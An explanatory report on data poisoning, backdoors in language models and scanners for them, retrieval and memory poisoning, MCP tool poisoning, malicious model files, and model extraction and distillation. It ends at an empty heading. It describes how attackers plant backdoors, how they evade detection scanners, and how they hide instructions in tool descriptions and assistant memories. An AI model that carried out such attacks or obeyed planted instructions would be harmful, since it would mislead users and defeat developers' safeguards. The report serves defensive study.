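People have deliberately put misleading material where AI companies' crawlers will collect it, and some say so openly. It is much harder to show that any of this material changed a model the public uses. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider planting a backdoor in a commercial model through its training data. Developers can look for poison before, during and after training, but researchers have tested most of these methods only on small models or simple backdoors.

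### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The project called this tactic "LLM grooming".

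A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on false stories the network had spread. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods 33% of the time. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* gives the breakdown: 33.5% of answers repeated the false claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive.

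In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower figure. In April 2025 they put each of 13 questions about Kremlin claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of these used it to support a falsehood.

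Ten of the 13 questions concerned obscure claims, and five came from NewsGuard's own report, so the choice of topics probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The wording may explain more of it. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain yes-or-no questions, whereas they say NewsGuard's prompts were designed to evade safety filters. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts or its scoring rules, which makes the disagreement hard to settle. A writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) later tried two of NewsGuard's prompts, and ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both claims, but the writer called the test anecdotal.

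Alyukov and colleagues blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever exists. All 34 citations of Pravda sites came from questions about obscure claims rather than claims that reputable media had widely debunked. This is reasonable evidence about search but weaker evidence about training, because a model that had learned a falsehood could repeat it without citing anything. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never cited a Pravda site. Those answers could have come from its training data, a search result it didn't cite, or a guess.

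Neither study separates the effects of training data from those of live web search. Sadeghi and Blachez mention "search results and web crawlers" together, and Alyukov and colleagues used the public versions of chatbots that were connected to search engines. Nukta's *Russian disinformation infects AI* reports that seven of NewsGuard's ten chatbots cited Pravda articles directly, which suggests that they found the articles through search. But Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* presents the audit as a case of articles entering training data. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to switch search off and compare models trained before and after a false story appeared.

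The articles may well have entered some training sets. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia contributors citing Pravda sites as sources, and developers commonly train on Wikipedia. But text in a training set doesn't necessarily change the finished model, and the planted preferences that Graf and colleagues studied mostly faded after fine-tuning.

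### Poisoning by artists and publishers

Some artists and website owners poison data openly to deter companies from training on their work without permission. Nightshade, a free tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, alters images in ways people can barely see. An image generator that trains on enough altured pictures of dogs may learn to produce something like a cat when a user asks for a dog. In its developers' tests, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a generator's response to one prompt. In 2025 another team presented LightShed, a program that companies could use to detect and remove Nightshade's changes.

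Owners of text websites have similar tools. Nepenthes, released in January 2025, traps crawlers in an endless series of linked pages of nonsense. Poison Fountain, a project publicised in January 2026, asks website owners to serve crawlers material with deliberate errors, including faulty code. Developers can remove nonsense fairly easily because it doesn't look like ordinary writing, but a subtle error in working code is harder to spot. These projects are good evidence that people are trying to poison training data, but there is no comparable public evidence that they have damaged a released model.

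### Why the lack of confirmed backdoors proves little

Backdoored models exist on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) downloaded two for their tests in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, but researchers had made both for study and put the word "backdoor" in the models' names.

A backdoor could easily escape notice. When Hu and colleagues gave their poisoned agents ordinary command-line tasks, the agents produced the attacker's command in 0.0% of samples. A user who accidentally entered the trigger might think the result was an ordinary mistake. Outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model's data or weights, and a company that found a backdoor might prefer not to announce it.

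The lack of reports may also mean that few attackers have tried. Poisoning a future model takes months and may fail, while a prompt injection can work the same day.

### Finding 250 documents in a billion

Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred documents are enough to plant a simple backdoor in a model. So few documents are far harder to find than poison that makes up a few per cent of the data. If reviewers read $n$ documents chosen at random from a dataset in which a share $r$ is poisoned, their chance of seeing at least one poisoned document is $1-(1-r)^n$. When 3% of the documents are poisoned, reading about 100 gives a 95% chance of finding one, and the reviewers then know what to search for. If 250 in a billion are poisoned, they would have to read about 12 million for the same chance.

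Automatic methods can have the same difficulty. One of them, spectral filtering, represents each document as a list of numbers, looks for directions in which some documents stand out, and removes the outliers (*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2026). Poison that makes up several per cent of the data can create such a direction, but a few hundred poisoned documents in a billion may have too little effect on the overall pattern to do so.

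False alarms do less harm when filtering training data than when filtering email. A developer who wrongly discards 1% of a billion documents loses ten million harmless ones, which may not noticeably affect the model. But nobody could check that many alarms, so the developer wouldn't learn whether there had been an attack.

The poison that a filter misses is the bigger problem. If 250 documents are enough, an attacker can get past a filter that catches 90% by planting 2,500. Using 99.5% less poison weakened even the more complex backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted with a rare string, but did not stop the attack completely.

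### Records of where data came from

A developer can record the address of each document, the date of collection and a hash of its contents. The hash guards against the expired-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues described. If a website later turns out to be malicious, the developer can use the records to find every document from it and every model trained on those documents.

A record doesn't show whether a document was already poisoned when the crawler collected it. A poisoned comment on a reputable news site, for example, would have a good record. This protection therefore has no detection rate in the usual sense, and attackers can adapt by posting on sites that developers trust.

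### Removing duplicates and filtering

Developers routinely remove near-identical documents, which would defeat an attacker who posted the same text thousands of times, but the attacker can respond by varying the text. Hu and colleagues had a language model write their most effective poison from combinations of 20 technical fields, 500 topics in each field and 50 styles, enough for 500,000 different documents. They added the poison to a public dataset that had already been cleaned, so the experiment does not measure how many of the documents would have survived cleaning.

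In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether filtering fine-tuning data removes poison. They told a model to love a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer general questions briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed to favour it. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers. When asked for a favourite, three other models trained on the Reagan version named him 6%, 74% and 96% of the time, while models trained on clean data never did.

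The researchers tried 11 defences, including a control that removed 10% of the examples at random. Others looked for unusual word frequencies, applied spectral filtering, or used a language model to judge the examples. The word-frequency checks and the language-model judge stopped standard poisoning attacks, but none of the defences consistently stopped this one. It evaded a judge that had a full description of the attack, and it still worked after another model rewrote every answer. A classifier trained on labelled samples of the poison chose correctly among five kinds of data only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

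This result matters most to a company that obtains a whole fine-tuning dataset from someone else. In the main tests every example was poisoned. In mixed datasets the effect depended on the share of poisoned examples, and 2,000 in 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000. An outsider who can plant only a few hundred documents in a huge dataset would probably achieve nothing with this method. The experiment also does not show how well a filter would find 250 documents that contain an odd trigger and gibberish. Such documents might be easier to recognise individually, but they are far rarer.

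### Further training on clean data

More training on clean data may weaken the effect of poison that gets through. Souly and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with a backdoor that made them switch from English to German. They continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, and the attack success rate slowly fell. It fell at different speeds in three models that had received the poison in different patterns, although the backdoor had worked almost every time in all three before the clean training. Three cases were too few to explain the difference.

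A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't test whether the backdoor is gone. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that in *Sleeper Agents*, training against attacks even made the backdoors harder to detect.

Some repairs change the model's internals. Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, then trains the model further to restore its performance. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied a language-switching backdoor in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Some internal features could be used to identify prompts containing the trigger almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the backdoored response. Switching off certain other features did suppress it. The researchers already had prompts containing the trigger, which a developer facing an unknown backdoor would not have.

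### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, designed a scanner for the harder case in which the defender has the finished model but knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's aim. It relies on a tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples, and works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.
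2. It groups similar outputs and extracts fragments that recur in them.
3. It places each fragment before ordinary questions and measures how the model's internal activity and answers change.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious fragments on more questions. If any of them changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The third step gives each fragment $x$ a score, averaged over a set of ordinary questions $P$:

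$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\gamma L_{\mathrm{attn}}+\delta L_{\mathrm{ent}}+\zeta L_{\mathrm{div}}\right].$$

The first term is low when the model processes the question almost independently of the fragment. The second is low when the answer becomes very predictable, and the third is low when the model's normal answer becomes unlikely. The constants $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ weight the three terms. A low total suggests a trigger.

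The main test used 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat a fixed hateful sentence. The scanner found 36 of them (88%). It also found five of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. For comparison, the team ran two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT is designed to reconstruct the attacker's fixed output, and ICLScan checks how easily a model learns a new backdoor from examples in its prompt. The table shows the share of fixed-output backdoors that each scanner found.

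| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the fixed-output test, which is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of the same result ($0.8^{13}\approx 0.05$). On a site with a million models, even a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them.

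The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's aim is also only partly true. The scanner's last step used one measure for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, so a defender would need a suitable measure for any other behaviour. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that this problem is unavoidable. A model that answers in Spanish when told to is also responding to a kind of trigger, so a defender who doesn't know what counts as malicious will flag many harmless behaviours.

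### How an attacker could avoid the scanner

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger phrase if part of it, or something similar, also activates the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that other words could activate planted backdoors. But the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned mostly ignored strings that resembled the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact phrase.

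An attacker could also avoid a fixed phrase. The length-based trigger in *MetaBackdoor* contains no particular string for a model to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning (2026)* describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. This suggests that the scanner's first step may find little when the trigger is a subject or a tone. The experiment did not test the complete scanner, however, because the texts were only 30 tokens long and the researchers didn't use Microsoft's 510 settings.

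Microsoft's team also didn't test backdoors that came from a few hundred documents in pretraining. They inserted theirs by fine-tuning models of up to 14 billion parameters, and a model may memorise poison more strongly when it is added that way. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner is no "silver bullet" and needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model available only through an API.

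Someone without a model's weights can still question it. Draganov and colleagues tried direct questions, an automated interviewer, and a method for open models that makes them complete phrases such as "My loyalty is to". These audits sometimes revealed the planted preference, but they did worse when the preference appeared only after a password.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish much less about checks on their own products. Staff at Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind helped write several of these studies, but the experiments used models prepared for research. In public reports on new models, developers usually describe data filtering in general terms, such as removing duplicates and low-quality text, and seldom state how much deliberately poisoned data the filters would catch. Customers of a closed model therefore have little basis to judge whether its developer could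 find a backdoor.

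## How are documents, memories and model files tampered with after training?

A model trained on clean data can still give poisoned answers, because a deployed system also depends on material added after training. Applications look up documents, assistants save notes about their users, and agents load descriptions of their tools. The company running the system may also have downloaded the model file from a public site. An attacker who tampers with any of these doesn't have to wait for a developer to train a new model or hope that the poison survives training. For the system's owner, deleting a false document is much easier than removing a backdoor from a model's weights.

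### How a planted document changes an answer

Retrieval software converts questions and documents into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $f_Q$ converts questions and $f_T$ converts documents, the score of document $T$ for question $Q$ is

$$S(Q,T)=\operatorname{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(T)\big),$$

where $\operatorname{Sim}$ measures how similar two lists are. The documents with the highest scores go into the context window. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions that an attacker's document must meet. It must score high enough for the software to select it, and it must then lead the model to the attacker's answer.

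They wrote each document in two parts, one for each condition. The first was the target question itself, since no text resembles a question more closely. The second was a short false passage, such as a story about Tim Cook leaving Apple to run OpenAI. They planted five documents per question in a database of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, and Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. When the planted documents contained only the question, the software always selected them, but the attack succeeded just 3% of the time. With only the false passages, it succeeded 69% of the time, because the software selected about half of them.

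This test favoured the attacker because the application retrieved only five documents per question, and the planted ones usually took all five places. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the method works only when the retrieved texts include more planted ones than correct ones.

In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) made the test harder by planting one document per question and choosing questions for which the software also found correct evidence. All the systems used GPT-5-mini. For each system, the table covers the questions it answered correctly without an attack and for which it received the planted document.

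| System | Plain false passage | Passage calling the correct sources outdated |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieves ten passages once | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Can search again before answering | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Writes programs to search and compare about 2,600 passages | 16.1% | 24.4% |

A fourth system, in which ten copies of the model each read one passage and then debated, did about as well as the second against the harder attack (45.5%). But it gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without an attack, perhaps partly because Korn's version differed from the original.

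### False facts and hidden instructions

The documents in these experiments are false but contain no commands, so a filter that looks for injected instructions may pass them. A system that compares facts across documents can miss a hidden instruction in an otherwise accurate page.

In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of attack on 13 models. They asked 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and replaced some of the top search results with pages meant to make the agent recommend a particular brand. The table gives the average success rate across the models.

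| What the attacker planted | Success rate |
|---|---|
| An instruction hidden in one page | 0.3% |
| A false claim hidden in the same places | 2.4% |
| A false claim only in the search engine's preview of a page | 1.2% |
| One page imitating an authoritative institution | 14.2% |
| Three apparently independent pages that agree | 24.8% |
| Three pages that cite one another | 37.2% |

Training models to ignore hidden commands may explain the low rate in the first row, but it seems to help much less against a convincing lie. The attacks in the last two rows used three pages, so those rows don't purely compare facts with instructions. Adding distinct sources raised the success rate, but repeating one source did not. Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker's pages were already at the top of the search results, and getting them there is a large part of the work in practice.

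The attacks' success rate varied by model, from zero on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.8% on GPT-5.4-mini to 31.4% on Gemini 3 Flash. Models that resisted these attacks did not always do well in a smaller test on add-ons for agents. When several fake sources recommended an invented add-on, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted it in 17 of 18 cases. Sonnet 4.6 made the opposite error, rejecting OpenClaw, a real agent framework, in eight of ten cases with no attack.

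An agent that keeps searching can also weaken the effect of a single bad page. In *SafeSearch* (2025), adding one unreliable website to the results misled GPT-4.1-mini in up to 90.5% of tests. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes later work in which agents often reduced the effect of one page by following up and cross-checking. The attack became much more successful when the attacker could add one page to the results of every search and make the pages support one another. For such agents, the number of pages an attacker can place per search matters more than the total number.

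### Filtering or cross-checking documents

Researchers have reported nearly perfect results for filters that screen each retrieved document, but some of those results depend on a detectable quirk of the attack. The code for *PoisonedRAG* puts the target question at the start of every planted passage. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, deleted only this question. The retrieval software still selected 93% of the passages, but the share that a filter called RAGuard missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. In their wider tests, RAGuard also rejected about 10% of harmless documents and added roughly half a second to each query on an ordinary processor.

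Kumar and Sahaym's paper is a preprint, and they rebuilt RAGuard themselves, so the original might do somewhat better. Still, they found that at least eight of 21 published tests of defences used poisoned text containing the target question, and 12 did not report the false-alarm rate at the setting the defence would use.

Cross-checking has better evidence behind it. Korn's most resistant design cut the harder attack's success rate from 81.9% to 24.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions, but the system has to search about 2,600 passages instead of ten. Korn could not tell whether the benefit came from the extra passages or from the way the system compared them, and did not adapt the attack to this design. A company that uses its own document collection can also restrict who may add to it, but that offers little protection against an employee who has permission.

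### One entry in an assistant's memory

Some assistants save facts about their users and add them to the context window in later conversations. Suppose an instruction in a blog post makes an assistant save a note that a certain company is the best cloud supplier. When the user asks for advice on suppliers months later, the model receives the note alongside the user's real preferences. The user may have forgotten the post by then, and the company doesn't need to reach them again.

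Companies have tried to plant instructions in AI assistants' memories. In February, Microsoft (2026) described websites with buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Each button opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Training a model to rank users' instructions above outside text doesn't help, because the request arrives as though the user had typed it.

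Microsoft researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free software for adding the buttons had made the method easy to copy.

These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the entry. It said that success varied between assistants and over time. The search could also miss buttons on websites whose links nobody had emailed.

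AgentPoison, a more technical attack tested in the laboratory, plants entries in memory that are retrieved when a trigger phrase appears. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time when less than 0.1% of the stored material was poisoned.

There is little evidence about how well protections work. Microsoft says it filters known attack patterns, separates users' instructions from outside content and lets users inspect their saved memories. It reports that it could no longer reproduce some earlier attacks on its Copilot assistant, but gives no test results. Turning memory off reliably stops a saved entry from affecting later conversations, but the assistant can then no longer use the personal details that make the feature useful. Deleting only suspicious entries keeps the other details, but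 the user has to recognise which entries are suspicious, and a note praising a well-known company may look like something the user once said.

### Tool descriptions

*When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) explains that an agent's model must receive at least each tool's name, description and expected inputs to choose a tool and use it. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the tool's supplier, who may be a stranger, writes this text.

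In tool poisoning, a supplier hides instructions in a tool's description, and the agent treats them as a necessary part of using the tool. For example, a description can claim that the agent must send every other tool's output to this one for a security check, which gives the supplier data from tools it doesn't own. The description is in the context window before the agent chooses a tool, so it can also affect how the agent uses other tools. *MCPTox* (2025) credits the security company Invariant Labs with naming the attack.

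After the user approves an honest description at installation, the supplier can replace it with a hostile one, and the agent reads the new version unless something checks for changes. *MCPXKIT* (2025) calls this a "rug pull", another attack that Invariant Labs first described.

Two surveys of public servers give very different counts. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) automatically extracted about 31,000 tools from four registries and found 18 servers with suspicious descriptions or other metadata. The documented cases were less sinister than the count suggests. One project was deliberately vulnerable, for teaching, and in five cases a description directly called other tools, apparently because its writer had not realized that this could confuse an agent.

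In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (2026) reported tool poisoning on 47 of 414 audited servers reachable over the internet, or 11%. The two surveys used different samples and detection methods, so they don't show that tool poisoning had become far more common. Neither count measures how many users were harmed. The audit also covered few servers compared with the more than 21,000 MCP-related addresses that another search had estimated. Of 464 servers that the researchers confirmed in one search, 193 were missing from the next, three days later, so a list of safe servers could quickly go out of date.

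Rules on tool calls, such as Progent's, have the best test results of the available protections, though Narisetty and colleagues found that they reduce the number of tasks completed and require extra model calls. But those test results come from attacks placed in a tool's output. *MCPTox* argues that such tests are unsuitable for judging attacks in tool descriptions, which act before the agent calls any tool. CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover a hostile supplier either, because it holds only if the tools are trustworthy.

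Software can prevent an unnoticed rug pull by storing a hash of the approved description and refusing to load any description that doesn't match. This detects every change to the text, but it can't show that the approved version wasn't malicious. Someone also has to review each legitimate update.

### Model files that run code

Some model file formats can contain a program as well as the model's numbers. Pickle, an older Python format, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can import and call a function, including one that runs commands on the computer. A malicious file can therefore steal data or delete files as soon as someone loads it. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists several other ways of saving models that have the same weakness, some of them built on Pickle.

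Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular repositories created on Hugging Face between July 2025 and June 2026 and found 9,544 Pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3%), including files from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

Hugging Face's scanner had marked 21 of these files as unsafe. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21, along with 685 files without a valid scan result, and found nothing malicious. This is reassuring about popular models, but the only evidence about the other 8,838 files is the scanner's label. Attackers may also prefer obscure repositories, which the survey left out. *PickleBall* (2025) cites a report by the security company ReversingLabs of malicious files that did reach the site.

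Scanners have trouble telling harmless models from attacks because both can use the same function. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of the 697 harmless files it managed to scan (25.4%). Attackers can also package a file so that the scanner can't find the instructions but the software that loads the model can. Qin and colleagues report seven examples of this that none of the three scanners they tried could read.

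Their own scanner, DITTO, follows the loading process without carrying out the dangerous steps, then uses a language model to assess what those steps would do. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. At that rate, it would raise about 67 false alarms on the 9,544 files in the survey if all were harmless. However, the researchers assembled the test themselves and included attacks they had devised. The language model reads text the attacker wrote, so an attacker could try to use prompt injection to make it misjudge a file.

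A stricter defense is a restricted loader, which runs only functions on an approved list. Such loaders also reject some harmless models. According to Qin and colleagues, the PickleBall loader rejected 51 of 252, or 20.2%.

### Safe formats and signatures

Safetensors, a newer format, avoids the problem by allowing only data in a fixed layout. The file can't hold instructions for the loader to run, so the protection doesn't depend on recognising an attack. It is the best-founded of these measures, though it has no detection rate to compare with DITTO's. Its main drawback is that models can't store custom Python objects in the file. Older models also need converting.

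Converting a model to safetensors can itself be risky. It usually involves loading the old file, which should happen on an isolated machine, and *PickleBall* cites work on hijacking these conversions on Hugging Face. Safetensors also doesn't protect against a faulty loader, harmful code elsewhere in the repository, or a backdoor in the weights, since backdoored weights are still ordinary numbers.

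A digital signature lets a downloader check whether a file has changed since its publisher signed it. The publisher calculates the signature from the file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if an attacker replaces the file on a download site. It still passes if the model was poisoned before the publisher signed it, or if the attacker signed the replacement with a stolen key. A signed Pickle file can still run code, so a company that downloads models also needs a format that can't. The company also has to get the public key from somewhere other than the page offering the file, since an attacker who controls that page can replace both.

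## How can a model be copied through its own interface?

Anyone with access to a closed model can use its answers to calculate some of its weights, or to train another model that behaves like it. The calculation is exact, but researchers have managed it for only one layer of a large commercial model. Training an imitation reveals none of the weights and copies the original imperfectly, but it works well enough that developers routinely do it with their own models. In 2026, US companies accused Chinese companies of imitating their models in this way.

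### Recovering the last layer

Before a model outputs a token, it reduces the text so far to a list of $d$ numbers, the hidden vector $h$. Its last layer turns this list into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

$$z=Wh.$$

Here $z$ is the list of scores, and $W$ is a table of weights with one row for each token and $d$ columns. The model then converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary is usually much larger than $d$. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a $d$ between 4,096 and 8,192.

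Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that this difference in size gives information away. Suppose a tiny model has four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers, with

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

An attacker sends three prompts and sees only the scores in the last column:

| Prompt | Hidden vector | Scores for the four tokens |
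|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| Second | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| Third | (5, 0) | (5, 0, 5, 10) |

The third list of scores is exactly twice the first minus the second. Any further list is also a combination of the first two, so the attacker can conclude that $d$ is 2. With a real model, the attacker sends random prompts until each new list is a combination of earlier ones. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model, that happened after about 2,048 prompts, which matches the true size of its hidden vector. Rounding errors keep the combinations from being exact, so the researchers look for a sharp drop in how much each extra dimension contributes.

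The same lists also reveal $W$, up to a linear change. For any invertible table $G$ with $d$ rows and columns,

$$Wh=(WG)(G^{-1}h).$$

In the example, doubling every number in $W$ and halving every hidden vector would leave all the scores unchanged. The attacker therefore recovers some version $WG$ of the layer but can't tell which version the model uses.

Real APIs did not return every score. OpenAI's API gave the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. The researchers could work out the other scores by lifting four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fixed reference token. OpenAI gave them permission to try this on five of its models.

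| OpenAI model | Size of the hidden vector | Cost of finding the size | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not disclosed | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not disclosed | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. To protect the weights, the researchers did not extract the last layer of the three newer models. OpenAI asked them not to publish the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models, but Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same leak independently. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's size at about 4,096, using queries that cost less than $1,000.

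The last layer is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the total. This is not enough to run the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, though its width gives a clue to the whole model's size. They also saw no obvious way to recover the earlier layers, because the calculations between them are not linear.

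OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs afterwards to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested, among other changes, refusing requests that both use logit bias and ask for probabilities, since having both made the attack about ten times cheaper. Hiding the probabilities alone would not have stopped the attack. The most efficient method that worked without them needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query for the method in the table.

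### Distillation step by step

An imitator doesn't need any of these scores, only ordinary answers. A developer who wants to distil a stronger "teacher" model into a "student" would typically do the following:

1. Choose prompts in the areas where the teacher is better, such as programming problems. Prompts with known answers are especially useful.
2. Send the prompts to the teacher and save its answers, along with its reasoning if the teacher will write it out. Discard the examples in which the final answer is wrong.
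3. Train the student on the remaining examples.
4. Test the student on new problems, and collect more examples where it does badly.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* describes the usual version for reasoning (2026). If $x_i$ is a question, $r_i$ the teacher's reasoning and $y_i$ its answer, training adjusts the student's probabilities $P_S$ to reduce

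$$-\sum_i \log P_S(r_i,y_i\mid x_i).$$

The student model learns through ordinary next-token training on the teacher's text. It could learn more from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token, but closed models often don't provide them, and the two models may split text into tokens differently.

The number of examples can be small. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. The paper was among more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents that Reuters reviewed for an investigation, which NDTV published as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

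A teacher can also help without supplying answers to imitate, by writing practice problems or by grading the student's attempts so that the student can learn by reinforcement.

A model's reasoning is the most valuable material for copying it. Developers usually hide the raw reasoning, but they may send it to the customer's software in encrypted form so that a later request can refer back to it. In July 2026, independent researchers found that they could get a strong model's encrypted reasoning in plain text by passing it to a weaker model from the same company. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, they tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the method no longer worked after the companies responded to their report.

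### What the student learns

A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs can learn much of the teacher's skill at reasoning, along with some of its flaws. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) cites several studies in which small models learned to reason well from such training, and others in which they also learned to write needlessly long reasoning.

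A student may not need the full reasoning. *CoT-Proxy* (2026) describes students that learned from summaries of it. One, built on Qwen3-32B, solved 21.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. It solved only 5.1% when it had to answer without reasoning first, whereas the original model lost little from the same restriction. The student's improvement therefore depended on reasoning before it answered. In a test on a smaller model, the researchers attached each summary to the wrong step and concluded from the results that the improvement came from the content of the summaries.

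Other researchers have tried to train a student model without the teacher's reasoning. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes a model that reads a question and the teacher's visible answer, then writes reasoning that could have led from one to the other. A student can train on this invented reasoning. The paper warns that even if the student improves, this does not show that the original reasoning has been recovered. By the same logic, a rival model's ability to reason well does not prove that its developer extracted hidden reasoning from another model.

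*Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites earlier findings that small models can struggle to learn from the reasoning of much stronger ones, even when that reasoning is correct. The style of the reasoning also seems to matter. *TraceForge* (2026) tested reasoning written in the style of the model family to which the student, the model being trained, belonged. With the same questions and answers, this reasoning produced better results than the teacher model's own, by 3.7 and 7.1 points in two comparisons. The margins are modest and come from the paper that proposed the method, but they suggest that hiding a model's original reasoning hinders a copyist less than one might expect.

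Safeguards are less likely to carry over. A student model learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its examples include refusals, and someone collecting programming answers has little reason to include any. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company's own experiments found gains in dangerous biological and cyber abilities even when the collected exchanges contained little on those subjects. The company published no figures, so other researchers can't judge how large the gains were.

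### The accusations of February 2026

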